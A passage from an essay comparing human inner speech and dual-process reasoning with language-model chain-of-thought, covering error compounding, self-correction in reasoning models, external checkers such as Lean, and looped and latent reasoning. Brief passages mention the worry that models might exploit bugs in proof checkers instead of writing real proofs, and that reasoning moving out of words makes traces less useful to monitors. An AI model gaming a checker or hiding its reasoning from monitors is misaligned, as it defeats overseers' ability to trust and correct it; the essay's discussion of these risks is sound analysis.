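The theory divides thinking into two types of process. According to *Metareasoning*, an article on how people monitor their own reasoning, Type 1 processes need little working memory and run to completion once triggered. Type 2 processes need working memory and let people think about hypothetical situations. Types 1 and 2 are roughly the fast System 1 and slow System 2 that Samuel Hammond had in mind, and only the slow type tends to be conscious.

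Theorists disagree about how intuition and deliberation interact, and *Intuitive thinking predicts false memory formation* describes the main options. In default-interventionist models, intuition supplies an answer, and deliberation may or may not correct it. In parallel models, both start at once and the person monitors them for conflict. Evidence for default-interventionist models would support a generator with a checker, but not specifically a generator of words, because intuition need not use words to propose an answer.

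### A bat, a ball and a tempting answer

In the original version of the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but *Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise* notes that the most common answer is 10 cents. Dual-process theorists usually say that people come up with 10 cents by intuition and fail to check it through deliberation.

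Raymond Arnold already knew this answer, so he changed the total to $2.25 and the difference to $2.00. The ball then costs 12.5 cents and the bat $2.125. The tempting answer of 25 cents would make the bat $2.25 and the total $2.50.

Arnold's account in *What's Your Cognitive Algorithm?* only partly fits the textbook pattern of intuition followed by correction. His deliberation was mostly a slower way of generating an answer, with very little checking. He doubted his answer of 25 cents because he knew he was doing a trick question, not because he had found an error in it. His algebra then produced a new answer without checking the old one. When he reached it, he wrote that he thought it was right and didn't actually care, since he was only studying his own thinking.

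The tempting answer may not be a hunch either. Arnold noticed that his first impulse was to subtract $2.00 from $2.25. If people were estimating the price by feel, we would expect their wrong answers to vary. Instead they cluster at exactly 10 cents, which suggests that many people calculated the answer but used the wrong calculation. The paper on noise calls the usual dual-process reading an oversimplification. It notes that researchers have mostly distinguished intuition from analysis by speed and control, and have paid less attention to how errors are distributed.

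### Correct answers that come first

Experiments in which people answer the same question twice pose a more serious challenge. Participants first answer as quickly as they can, sometimes while holding something in memory, which should leave them little capacity to deliberate. Then they get time to rethink. If deliberation produced the correct answers, most of those answers should appear only the second time.

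*Single-Heuristic Reasoning* reports that when participants answered a problem and then rethought it, the vast majority of their analytical final answers (in the bat-and-ball puzzle, the correct ones) were the same as their first answers. Time pressure and memory load make such answers only slightly less common. The psychologist Wim De Neys, who has run many experiments of this kind, and others conclude that correct answers are often intuitive. In the hybrid models that grew out of this work, several intuitions arise together, some of them correct, and people deliberate mainly when two of them are about equally strong.

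The claim that deliberate reasoning is a generator of words with a checker on top predicts that people will start out wrong and then correct themselves. On a puzzle where the most common answer is wrong, only a small minority do this. Most people are either wrong throughout or right from the start, which is some evidence against the claim.

One defence of the claim is that good intuitions may come from earlier checking. Arnold imagines a toddler who touches a hot stove and gets hurt. Later the child thinks of touching the stove, remembers the pain and holds back. Eventually the idea no longer occurs to the child. An adult who solves the bat-and-ball puzzle instantly may have been through something similar with algebra at school, and Arnold himself remembered the original version's answer, 5 cents. On this view, people acquire good intuitions by checking, even if they do little of it on any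 given occasion.

These puzzles are also short. Nobody can work out a legal argument or plan a house move in five seconds, so experimenters would find no correct first answers on tasks like those. nostalgebraist was describing long stretches of argument when he wrote about his babbler and critic, and the experiments provide little evidence about those.

### Thinking without a conscious critic

Before language models could write a decent paragraph, two philosophers had proposed accounts of inner speech that sound like the layering claim. But in both accounts, the conscious part does much less of the judging than in that claim.

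In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Daniel Dennett objected to theories in which a speaker begins with a finished message, because he thought they left unexplained how the message was composed. He proposed instead that many words and phrases compete at once, as do the things a person might want to say. A handy phrase can help determine what the person ends up meaning. In his account, the brain contains several partial drafts at any time, and no inner reader approves one for release. Which draft counts as conscious depends on its later effects, such as what the person remembers and reports.

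This account has a generator, but candidates are rejected by losing to one another, mostly before the person hears any words in their head. nostalgebraist's critic evaluates a stretch of monologue after he has heard it. The slips of the tongue discussed earlier are some evidence against the least constrained version of Dennett's competition, since speakers who said the wrong word usually carried on with the sentence they had meant. Dennett could reply that the intention was itself a strong competitor.

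Peter Carruthers nearly reverses the layering claim. He holds that people are conscious only of things with a sensory character, such as sights, feelings, mental images and the sound of inner speech, and that judgments and decisions happen unconsciously. On his view, a woman who says to herself "I'd better take the train" hears the sentence and interprets it as a decision, using much the same abilities she would use to interpret a friend who said it. Once the sentence is conscious, other processes can react to it, perhaps with a feeling of doubt, and she may then say something else to herself. Carruthers thinks deliberation consists of repeated cycles of this kind, each relying on the fast, unconscious processes that dual-process theorists call System 1.

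Arnold suspected the 25 cents before he had worked anything out, which fits this account well. Carruthers therefore agrees that we propose words and react to them, but he thinks the words are conscious and the critic is unconscious. If he is right, nostalgebraist hears his babbler and feels his critic's verdicts, but doesn't observe how the critic reaches them. Introspection can't show which account is correct, because both predict the same experience of a sentence followed by a sense that it isn't right.

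Another possibility is that there are no separate layers. Antikythera's *Generality*, a book chapter, observes that one language model can behave like System 1 when it has to answer at once and like System 2 when it writes out intermediate steps. Chatbots tend to take the same mistaken shortcuts as people when they answer immediately, and they avoid many of these errors when they reason step by step. The chapter suggests that human reasoning may also be one system that runs once or many times. That would explain how deliberate reasoning could have evolved, since animals already had the system. The comparison shows that the two styles of thinking don't require separate machinery, though the human brain may still use it.

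### Errors that a model cannot take back

For models, the best-known argument about missing checkers is a piece of arithmetic. Suppose a model writes its answer in steps and each step is right with a probability of 99 percent. If errors are independent and the model never repairs them, then:

chance that all n steps are right = (1 − error rate)ⁿ

For 50 steps this is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 percent. For 100 steps it is 37 percent, and for 500 steps less than 1 percent. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made the argument famous. In September 2025, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he was still using it against models that write one token at a time, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

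Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and notes that it assumes a constant error rate, independent errors, and no recovery from errors.

Assuming that errors are independent can make a text seem either more or less reliable than it is. A model annotating a chess game may write that the queen has been captured when it hasn't. Chess books rarely make that mistake, so the model has been trained on few examples of text that continues from it, and its next move is more likely to be wrong as well. On the other hand, most tokens hardly matter. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that only about 9 percent of tokens depend much on distant context. In "My sister lives in Lima", the choice of "Lima" can cause errors throughout a page of text, unlike the choice of "in". If only 90 tokens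 in a text of 1,000 are risky, and each has a 99 percent chance of being right, the whole text will be right about 40 percent of the time. If all 1,000 were equally risky, the figure would be 0.004 percent. The paper bases its case on other people's results and acknowledges that nobody has yet measured the number of key tokens and the error rates for key and other tokens together on one test.

The assumption that errors are permanent matters most for the layering claim, because a checker is supposed to make them temporary. Miranda suggests comparing LeCun's formula with a model in which the text is either on track or off track at each step, and can return. Here is an invented case. The text goes off track 1 percent of the time and, when it is off, comes back 10 percent of the time. In the long run:

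chance of being on track = recovery rate ÷ (recovery rate + error rate) = 0.10 ÷ 0.11 = 0.91

The chance that the work is sound when it ends is about 91 percent after 50 steps and stays there after 500. Some earlier steps may have been wrong, but for a maths problem people usually care about the final result. Even a fairly poor ability to recover from errors therefore changes the conclusion completely. Some theorists still leave recovery out. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error.

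### Learning to start again

Reasoning models contradicted that assumption. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained one of the first openly available reasoning models. DeepSeek started from a base model and skipped the usual stage of training it to imitate worked examples. The prompt told the model to reason first and then answer. A program rewarded it for using that format and getting the final answer right, regardless of how it reasoned.

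During training, the reasoning traces of DeepSeek's R1-Zero grew longer and began to include checks and alternative approaches. At one point the model's use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American maths competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. DeepSeek's finished model, R1, had further training to make its reasoning more readable.

The paper's example is an equation with nested square roots. The model squares both sides twice, gets a messy fourth-degree equation, writes "Wait, wait. Wait." and starts over, as if a critic had rejected a bad draft. The second attempt also begins by squaring both sides, and the extract stops before the answer, so readers can't tell whether starting over helped.

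d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for such reversals in more than a million traces, mostly from a small model they had trained on crosswords, maths problems and a sliding-block puzzle called Rush Hour. They used GPT-4o to find places where a trace dropped one strategy for another. This happened in about 6 percent of traces. For the small model, traces with a reversal were right 2.6 percent of the time, and traces without one 16.4 percent.

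That gap is misleading. By the paper's counts, more than four fifths of the small model's reversals came from Rush Hour, which it almost never solved with or without a reversal. On maths alone, the figures were 14 percent with a reversal and 33 percent without. Comparing traces on the same problem reduced the difference to about 8 percentage points. Even this doesn't prove that reversals do harm, since a model may be more likely to change course when it is already going wrong. The method also required an explicit cue such as "wait" or "actually", so it would have missed corrections made without one.

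In a more informative test, the researchers had the model answer each maths problem, then ran it again with an added line telling it to reconsider. Accuracy rose from 32 to 41 percent. About 50,600 wrong answers became right, and 23,500 right answers became wrong. Some of the gain may have come simply from a second attempt. Still, the small model could evidently improve on its first answers, and it seldom reconsidered them without prompting. *The Shape of Overthinking* also treats a little self-correction within a trace as healthy, despite finding late bursts of it in wrong answers.

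A model can reverse its answer without an inner monologue. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) examines a model that works through multiple-choice questions in its activations rather than in words, while researchers read off which answer it favours at each step. In 32 percent of cases, the model settled on one answer for at least three steps and then settled on another. It was more accurate in those cases than in the rest. The abandoned answer was the wrong option most similar in meaning to the question 72 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent expected by chance. The default-interventionist account of the bat-and-ball problem describes much the same pattern, in which a superficially attractive answer comes first and a better one later.

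One of nostalgebraist's reasons for expecting so little of language models was that they can't delete a bad start, and he was right that they can't. R1-Zero's first attempt at the equation stays in its input for the rest of the trace, much as a person who rejects an idea usually remembers having had it. But the word "wait" stays there too, and after training, it makes a fresh attempt more likely than another line of the old one. He seems not to have expected that the generator could learn to do the rejecting, so that one network would be both babbler and critic in a single stream of text.

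Unlike the models he was writing about, though, R1-Zero was trained with a separate checker, a program that marked its answers. The checker was no longer used after training, so its only remaining effect is the habits the generator learned.

### How much a checker adds

A checker's value depends on which answers it accepts, whether it is part of the generator or separate from it. Suppose a generator produces 100 answers, 60 of them right, and its checker accepts 90 percent of the right answers and 20 percent of the wrong ones. The checker then accepts 54 right answers and 8 wrong ones, so 87 percent of the accepted answers are right.

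If the checker tends to miss the same errors the generator makes, and accepts 70 percent of the wrong answers, it still passes 54 right answers but also passes 28 wrong ones. Only 66 percent of the answers it accepts are then right, an improvement of six points from checking every answer.

| Generator is right | Checker accepts right answers | Checker accepts wrong answers | Accepted answers that are right |
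|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 20% | 87% |
| 60% | 90% | 70% | 66% |
| 60% | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| 5% | 90% | 20% | 19% |
| 5% | 90% | 0.1% | 98% |

The bat-and-ball problem shows how a check can miss an error when it relies on the same misreading that caused it. Someone who reads "costs $2.00 more than the ball" as "costs $2.00" will answer that the ball costs 25 cents. If they then check that $2.00 and $0.25 add up to the $2.25 total, the sum works and they feel reassured. To catch the error, they would have to reread the problem and work out the difference between the prices, which is $1.75 instead of $2.00.

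Models have this problem too. *RefineBench* (2025) asked models to improve their answers over several turns. DeepSeek-R1 checked and corrected itself a good deal in its first turn, but much less in later ones, where it mostly went back over what it had already fixed. It also had trouble keeping correct answers. The paper concluded that DeepSeek-R1 refines its work poorly without outside guidance, particularly when its first answer is wrong.

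Repeated attempts can act as a crude checker if the errors differ each time. When Guo and colleagues took R1-Zero's most common answer over 16 attempts, its AIME score rose from 77.9 to 86.7 percent. Arbuzov and colleagues explain that slips in reasoning tend to happen at different places in different attempts, so the attempts agree more often on the right answer than on any one wrong answer. They add that voting can't remove mistakes caused by a gap in knowledge, because the gap produces the same sort of mistake every time.

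The same goes for adding a second checker. If it has the same error rates as the first one in the table but makes its mistakes independently, 97 percent of the answers that pass both checkers are right. But if it makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, the figure stays at 87 percent no matter how many times you run it.

The lower rows of the table are closer to nostalgebraist's description of himself, in which the critic rejects most of what the babbler offers. When only 5 percent of ideas are good, a person whose checker accepts one bad idea in five will believe mostly bad ideas. Even with this generator, a strict checker can ensure that most accepted ideas are good, but it takes about 22 attempts to get each one. If people work this way, either their critics are very good, their babblers are better than they seem, or a lot of what they believe is wrong.

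### A checker outside the generator

Mathematics has a checker that comes close to the last row. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. There are too many steps to check by hand, so mathematicians write the proof as code in software such as Lean. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows, regardless of how confident the writer sounds.

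On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Under LeCun's formula, a writer who got 99.9999 percent of lines right, independently and without repairing any errors, would have about a one in 24 million chance of getting every line right. Errors therefore had to be recoverable. Miranda gives Lean's checker as an example of how this can happen, because it can reject a faulty step and the model can try again.

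A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and several checkers in different programming languages accepted the proof. One of them checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Sutherland ran his checks with the help of Claude Code, an AI programming tool, but the checkers' results didn't depend on Claude's assessment of the proof.

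As in the arithmetic above, the reason for using several checkers is that a bug in one would hopefully not be in another, as Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche*. During 2026, AI models became very good at finding such bugs, and some people worried that a model might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had seen no model do this unless someone asked it to. In response to the worry, he built con-leche, a checker with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. Con-leche was one of the checkers that accepted Alpöge's proof.

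Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and is false. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of the false version. A misstatement that happened to be true and easy to prove would be harder to notice, because Lean would accept the proof. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, of which about 290 came with Lean code, and in around 38 of those the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For the Riemann hypothesis, human experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib.

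A checker like this can verify few of the things that people or models say. Someone can write the Riemann hypothesis in Lean because mathematicians have agreed on exactly what it means and what would count as proving it. You can't work out where a person's sister lives by logic alone, even though that is a much easier question.

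## Does writing out steps do for a model what talking to oneself does for a person?

A model that writes out its working does better on many problems even if it never checks or corrects anything, mainly because it can do only a fixed amount of sequential computation for each token. The activations pass through the layers once. The largest Llama 3.1 has 126 layers, so it computes each token in 126 steps, whether that token is "the" or the answer to a long sum.

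*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) includes an example from a standard set of school maths problems. John writes 20 pages a day. How long will it take him to write three books of 400 pages each? A model trained to show its working writes 3 × 400 = 1200, then 1200 ÷ 20 = 60, and then the answer. By the time it gets to the division, "1200" is part of the text, so the model processes it from the first layer like any other token and can use all its layers to divide it by 20.

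A model that has to answer immediately can't do this. Somewhere in its activations it has to work out 1200, or something that does the same job, and still have enough layers left for the division. If the product isn't ready until near the top, it's too late, because no layer can send a result back to a lower one. Roughly:

longest chain of dependent steps = number of layers × number of tokens written

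An immediate one-token answer from the 126-layer model can depend on a chain of at most 126 steps. If the model first writes 99 tokens of working, the limit rises to 12,600 steps.

Writing out steps is limited by how little a token holds. In a model with a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens, each token carries at most 17 bits, while each layer outputs 16,384 numbers. Putting a result like "1200" into words loses nothing, but putting a vague sense that a chess position favours White into words loses some of it.

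Ferreira and his co-authors compared small models, with about a billion weights each, on problems like the one about John. The models trained to answer immediately got 25.5 percent right, and those trained to write the steps got 61.9 percent. On multiple-choice questions about everyday common sense, the models that wrote steps did slightly worse (62.9 percent against 68.3). Such questions probably depend more on what the model already associates with each option than on a chain of results.

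This kind of gain became famous in 2022. *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, by the philosopher Cameron Buckner, describes an early result in which a version of GPT-3 solved 17.7 percent of a set of arithmetic problems. With the same weights, it solved 78.7 percent when researchers added a phrase such as "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. In another well-known paper that year, Jason Wei and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt. Reasoning models made such prompting mostly unnecessary, because they are trained to write out their working without a reminder and to write more when a problem needs it.

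### Do the words themselves matter?

Some of the benefit may come from having more tokens, whatever they contain. Buckner describes an experiment by Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, who trained models to write rows of dots before answering. The models then scored 94 to 100 percent on two artificial tasks they couldn't otherwise solve. A dot doesn't record a result, so it can't lengthen the chain of steps as a written result like "1200" does. But each dot gives the model another set of activations to compute in parallel, which was enough for these tasks.

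Prystawski, Li and Goodman, by contrast, think that written steps connect things the model never saw together in training. The model may have read a great deal about how A relates to B and how B relates to C, but nothing about how A relates to C. Once it has written B, it can use what it knows about how B relates to C. On this account, the content of the steps is essential, and dots would not help.

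The words that make a trace sound like a person muttering seem to matter least. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025), researchers made a small reasoning model much less likely to write "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and a few similar words. Its accuracy on competition maths hardly changed at any level of difficulty, and its responses were about 1,000 tokens shorter. The model could presumably still change course without writing those words.

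### Taking the words away from people

Children talk to themselves more when a task is hard, at least in some studies, which suggests that the talk is useful but doesn't prove it. To find out what adults use inner speech for, psychologists occupy it. In a method called articulatory suppression, participants repeat "the" or "da", or recite the months, while they do something else. Since doing two things at once is hard anyway, Alderson-Day and Fernyhough recommend a comparison task without words, such as tapping a pattern in space. If repeating a word does more damage than tapping, the participants were probably using inner speech. (Rows of dots serve a similar purpose in experiments on models, because they add computation without adding words.)

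Suppression does the most damage when people have to remember a list in order. *Differences in Verbal and Visuospatial Forward and Backward Order Recall* reports a meta-analysis of 16 experiments in which suppression had very large effects, whether people recalled the list forwards or backwards. Hearing irrelevant speech had only a weak effect, so the sound of words is not the main problem.

Suppression also makes it harder to keep track of a changing rule. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, participants sort cards by a feature such as colour, and the rule later changes without warning. According to *The influence of articulatory suppression on the control of implicit sequence knowledge*, Dunbar and Sussman found that people under suppression more often stuck to the old rule the first time it changed, while people who listened for tones did not. Researchers also use suppression to disrupt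 switching between addition and subtraction. Nedergaard and Lupyan's participants with little inner speech managed this switching about as well as everyone else, perhaps because they had spent years relying on other methods, whereas suppression removes a person's usual method and gives them no time to find another.

Inner speech may also help people combine different kinds of information. Buckner cites experiments by Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues in which adults had to get their bearings using both the shape of their surroundings and another cue, as in "to the left of the blue wall". Adults who were repeating distracting sentences did worse.

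Other abilities depend much less on words. *Variability and methodological choices in articulatory suppression tasks* explains that researchers who study visual memory routinely have participants repeat a syllable to stop them from naming what they see. This technique, called articulatory suppression, would make little sense if it also eliminated visual memory. The review notes that laboratories use a wide variety of suppression tasks, which makes their results harder to compare. People with severe aphasia can still do arithmetic and solve logic problems, though Buckner cites a study in which people with aphasia were slower and less accurate on tasks that required abstract thought.

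Much of what inner speech does for people is help them remember words and rules. A model doesn't have that problem, because "1200" stays in its text until the text exceeds the model's limit. Its trace is more like notepaper. Raschka makes the same comparison in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and*, where he says that a well-prepared student probably uses less notepaper in a maths exam. Long multiplication is hard to do in your head partly because you forget the earlier digits, and inner speech is a poor substitute for writing them down.

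Inner speech may also do more than aid memory. Like some other philosophers, Kompa (2023) holds in *Inner Speech and ‘Pure’ Thought* that it is sometimes the thinking itself, partly because some thinking consists of social practices that people have learned to carry out alone. For example, someone who silently argues for and against accepting a job offer is doing what two people do in a conversation, and need not have first worked out the argument without words. A model's written arithmetic fits this view fairly well, since the division uses the "1200" that the model wrote.

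### Longer traces and longer thinking times

If traces and human thinking do similar work, the problems that take people longest should also produce the longest traces. A group led by Evelina Fedorenko, who co-wrote the paper arguing that language is mainly for communication, gave people and reasoning models seven kinds of problem, timing the people and counting the models' tokens. The two measures rose together, MIT News reports in *The cost of thinking*. For both people and models, arithmetic took the least effort and a set of coloured-grid puzzles took the most. Andrea de Varda, who ran the study, said it was as if the models were talking to themselves.

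Hu and Wang (2026) report in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* that, within one kind of problem, DeepSeek-R1's token counts had an average correlation of 0.57 with the time people took, which accounts for about a third of the variation. Across the seven kinds of problem the correlation was 0.97, but that figure is based on only seven data points.

A correlation like this could arise even if people and models reason differently. Adding three numbers takes more steps than adding two for anything that works through them in order. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) objected that the study's conclusion relied on an untested causal link. They changed the setting that controls how much gpt-oss-120b reasons and found almost no effect on accuracy in five of six tasks. The model also wrote long traces for "2 +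 2", and they suspected that trace length partly reflects a learned tendency to be wordy. De Varda and colleagues replied that they were claiming a similarity in where people and models put effort, not in the procedure they follow.

Hu and Wang's experiment supports that narrower claim. They compared token counts for easier and harder versions of the same arithmetic, such as sums with and without carrying, and the harder version produced more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons. Carrying reliably slowed people down when the sums were in digits but not when they were in words, and the larger model's token counts showed much the same difference. A general tendency to produce long outputs wouldn't explain this pattern. The correlation between token counts and people's times also stayed the same when they changed the effort setting, but this is weaker evidence because the setting hardly altered the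 length of the arithmetic traces.

Hu and Wang also cite an experiment in which small models learned to imitate the traces of reasoning models. The imitations were still long and deliberative, but the correlation between their length and the time people took fell from 0.64 to 0.34. A trace can look like careful thought without getting longer where people need more time. Imitation mostly copies the style, so the match with human effort seems to come from reinforcement learning.

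Reading time could inflate these correlations, because a long problem takes people longer to read and may also give a model more to write about. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) tested this with problems about finding the best explanation. Problem length and response time were strongly correlated (0.67), but gpt-oss-120b's token counts still tracked people's times after controlling for length. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found no general match on tasks with made-up words, although one model, o4-mini, wrote more for the items that took people longer. People probably judge made-up words largely by how they look and sound, which would leave little for a model to work through in steps.

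### A language model as one part of a mind

Buckner thinks people expect too much of a language model when they ask whether it is intelligent or conscious by itself. A model trained only on text has no lasting goals, no body and no memory of its own life, and it blends the words of millions of writers. He suggests treating it as a model of the language faculty and using it for the jobs inner speech does in a larger mind. It could hold a plan in words, direct attention, and pass information between parts that otherwise share no format.

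His clearest example is a robot system from Google called Inner Monologue. One program describes the scene in English, another reports whether the last action worked, and a language model reads these reports and writes the next step. When someone tells the system to put all the blocks in mismatching bowls, the language model writes a goal, such as the yellow block in the blue bowl, and then an instruction to pick up the yellow block. The other programs report what happened, and the loop repeats. When the researchers made a block too heavy to lift and gave this as a hint, the language model proposed finding a lighter one.

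Another system, Tree of Thoughts, has GPT-4 propose several next steps in the Game of 24, judge which could still lead to 24, and drop the rest. It solved 74 percent of the problems, compared with 7.3 percent for GPT-4 without this help. The model's words are candidates in a search organised by another program, much as nostalgebraist imagined for his babbler.

Buckner's proposal requires only that words play a similar role in people and models, not that the brain produces them the way a model does. The experiments on how people get their bearings are some evidence that people use language to combine information from different sources. But he doesn't think only language can play this role. If that were true, people who report almost no inner speech could hardly reason, and they plainly can. He expects that people can do much of the same reasoning with images, gestures or counting on their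 fingers.

Since the robot experiment, engineers have also found ways to pass information between the parts of a system without using English. A single network can now take in pictures as well as text, so it no longer needs a written description of the blocks. Parts that share activations have less need for an inner voice to connect them.

### Did text-davinci-003 talk to itself?

A model might also produce something like inner speech before its first visible word. In *Might text-davinci-003 Have Inner Speech?*, Mann and Gregory (2024) looked for signs of this in a relative of the original ChatGPT, although they thought it very unlikely. They defined inner speech as internal representations with linguistic structure that an agent generates and can access. When they asked the model about it, it generated replies claiming that it had inner speech and rehearsed its answers. It would probably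 have generated these claims whether or not it had inner speech, because it learned from people who do.

They then gave it tasks that people would normally do by talking silently to themselves. In one, it had to give only the last word of its answer. For the first man on the moon, it wrote "Armstrong". For the second line of "Jingle Bells", it wrote "Bells", while a person would run through "in a one-horse open" and say "sleigh". In the other task, it judged rhymes. It was right about "wood" and "could", but it denied that "shorten" rhymes with the invented word "lorten", saying that one has an "o" sound and the other has an "o" sound.

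Mann and Gregory called the evidence mixed at best. The successes are weak evidence because the model could have given the same answers without any inner sentence. "Armstrong" is a common short answer to that question, and poems and songs contain many words that rhyme with "could". The failures are also weak evidence, since a model might produce inner words and still have little information about how they sound. Mann and Gregory asked only a handful of last-word questions and left random sampling on. A better test would turn sampling off, use questions whose full answers end unpredictably, and check over hundreds of cases whether the single word matches the end of the full answer.

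Even that version would show only that the model had computed its ending in advance. The "rabbit" experiment on Claude's rhymes is more informative because the researchers worked on the activations directly, but they found only a word planned ahead, which is much less than a silent sentence. Mann and Gregory themselves concluded that conversation is a poor test for this, since a good enough text predictor should pass whether or not anything like inner speech occurs.

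### How much models do without writing

Recent models can do a surprising amount before they write anything. Researchers measure this with a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates it for a model OpenAI released in September 2026, with no written reasoning allowed. The researchers think Astra's horizon is probably between 15 and 40 minutes, compared with about three minutes for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5.

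That estimate depends heavily on how Astra is assumed to perform on long tasks. Astra scored at least 98 percent on ten of the 37 sets of problems, and the collection contained too few long tasks to show where it starts to fail. A straightforward fit gave an estimate of two and a half hours. The researchers then added ten imaginary sets, with tasks of two to 96 hours, and assumed Astra would fail all of them, which lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes, with a range of eight minutes to an hour. One commenter saw no reason to assume complete failure on tasks of two to four hours and preferred to say only that the horizon is "somewhere north of 8 minutes". *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* mentions a separate 30-minute estimate from the UK AI Security Institute for maths alone.

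Without writing out steps, Astra solved 77 percent of a set of competition maths problems, and GPT-5.5 solved 39 percent. But Astra solved only 24 percent of the crosswords and 15 percent of the KenKen puzzles, in which a solver fills a grid with numbers that satisfy arithmetic rules. A horizon of 20 minutes therefore doesn't mean 20 minutes of silent monologue. Some tasks take people a long time for reasons that don't affect a model, while others require many steps that each depend on the last.

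Even a model as strong as Astra benefits from extra tokens. When the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 after each question, its score on the competition problems rose by about 12 percentage points, although the numbers were irrelevant to the maths.

Subramani's *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without* shows more directly how many dependent steps Astra can take. He wrote questions in which each fact leads to the next and told the model to answer with its first token. One question asks which chemical element's atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after. Subramani made the question harder by describing Belgrade more and more indirectly.

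| How the question identifies Belgrade | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

*(In the second row, as in Subramani's wording, "farthest down" means the farthest-downstream national capital on the river.)*

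Astra becomes less accurate with each extra link in the chain, as we would expect if it has to work through the whole chain in one pass through its layers. Subramani thinks a person who knew all the facts could answer any of these questions in under two minutes. A model that wrote out its steps could record each fact and use a new pass for the next step.

Another way to fit in more steps is to run the same layers several times before choosing a token. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) describes one such looped model, which runs its 48 layers four times for a total depth of 192. Raschka reports experiments in which extra loops improved multi-step maths without increasing the number of facts a model could store. In another experiment, performance on choosing plausible endings for short passages levelled off after about eight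 loops, but maths and programming kept improving. Written steps help in a similar pattern, which supports the idea that a good part of their value is the extra sequential computation.

The news site The Information reported that Astra is a looped model, but OpenAI has not confirmed it. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said only that the depth of computation in its current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Subramani suspects that even one extra loop helps a lot, because the model can look up facts in its early layers a second time. Raschka thinks better training explains most of Astra's improvement.

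Latent chain-of-thought methods keep the sequence of steps but leave out the words. The model feeds its top-layer activations back in at the bottom as its next input instead of sampling a token, so it doesn't have to compress each result into 17 bits. In Ferreira and colleagues' comparison, two such models scored about 56 percent on the school maths problems, achieving more than four fifths of the improvement that written steps gave. On the commonsense questions they scored 64 and 66 percent, slightly better than the model that wrote its steps and slightly worse than the one that answered immediately.

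Ordinary reasoning models still seem to work out much of the answer as they write. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu et al., 2026) found only a coarse hint of the final answer in a model's activations early in a trace. On problems that combine several steps, a clear signal of the answer appeared only at the end.

### How close the parallel is

Written steps and inner speech both let a partial result feed into the next step, and both help with some tasks far more than others. Both also tend to get shorter as the person or model gets better at the task. But people depend less on the words. A person can stop talking, aloud and inwardly, and keep working on a problem because activity in the brain keeps circulating, while a standard language model has to add a token to continue computing. Taking away the written steps removes most of small models' ability at school maths, a much bigger loss than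 severe aphasia caused in the men who could still subtract.

Looped and latent models are closer to people in this respect, since they can take more steps without producing words. De Varda thinks that ordinary reasoning models may already do their real computation in a non-linguistic form, partly because their traces sometimes contain nonsense and still end in the right answer. Training for latent reasoning faintly resembles Vygotsky's account of childhood. In one method that Ferreira and colleagues tested, the same network learns to write the steps out and to reproduce their effect without writing them. But a child moves from private speech to inner speech over several years and for its own purposes, while developers train the model this way to save tokens.

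If more reasoning moves out of words, a trace will become a less complete record of how a model solved a problem, even if what remains is accurate. But a short trace may simply mean the model made fewer false starts. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that looped models as a group write less revealing traces than ordinary models of similar size or depth. Still, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's traces are less informative to people monitoring it than its predecessor's, and says that auditors need methods beyond reading them.

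## Does the inner voice, human or machine, report the real causes of a decision?

Monitoring a model by reading its trace relies on the trace including whatever decided the answer. Even when people are sincere, their explanations of their own choices often leave out the real causes.

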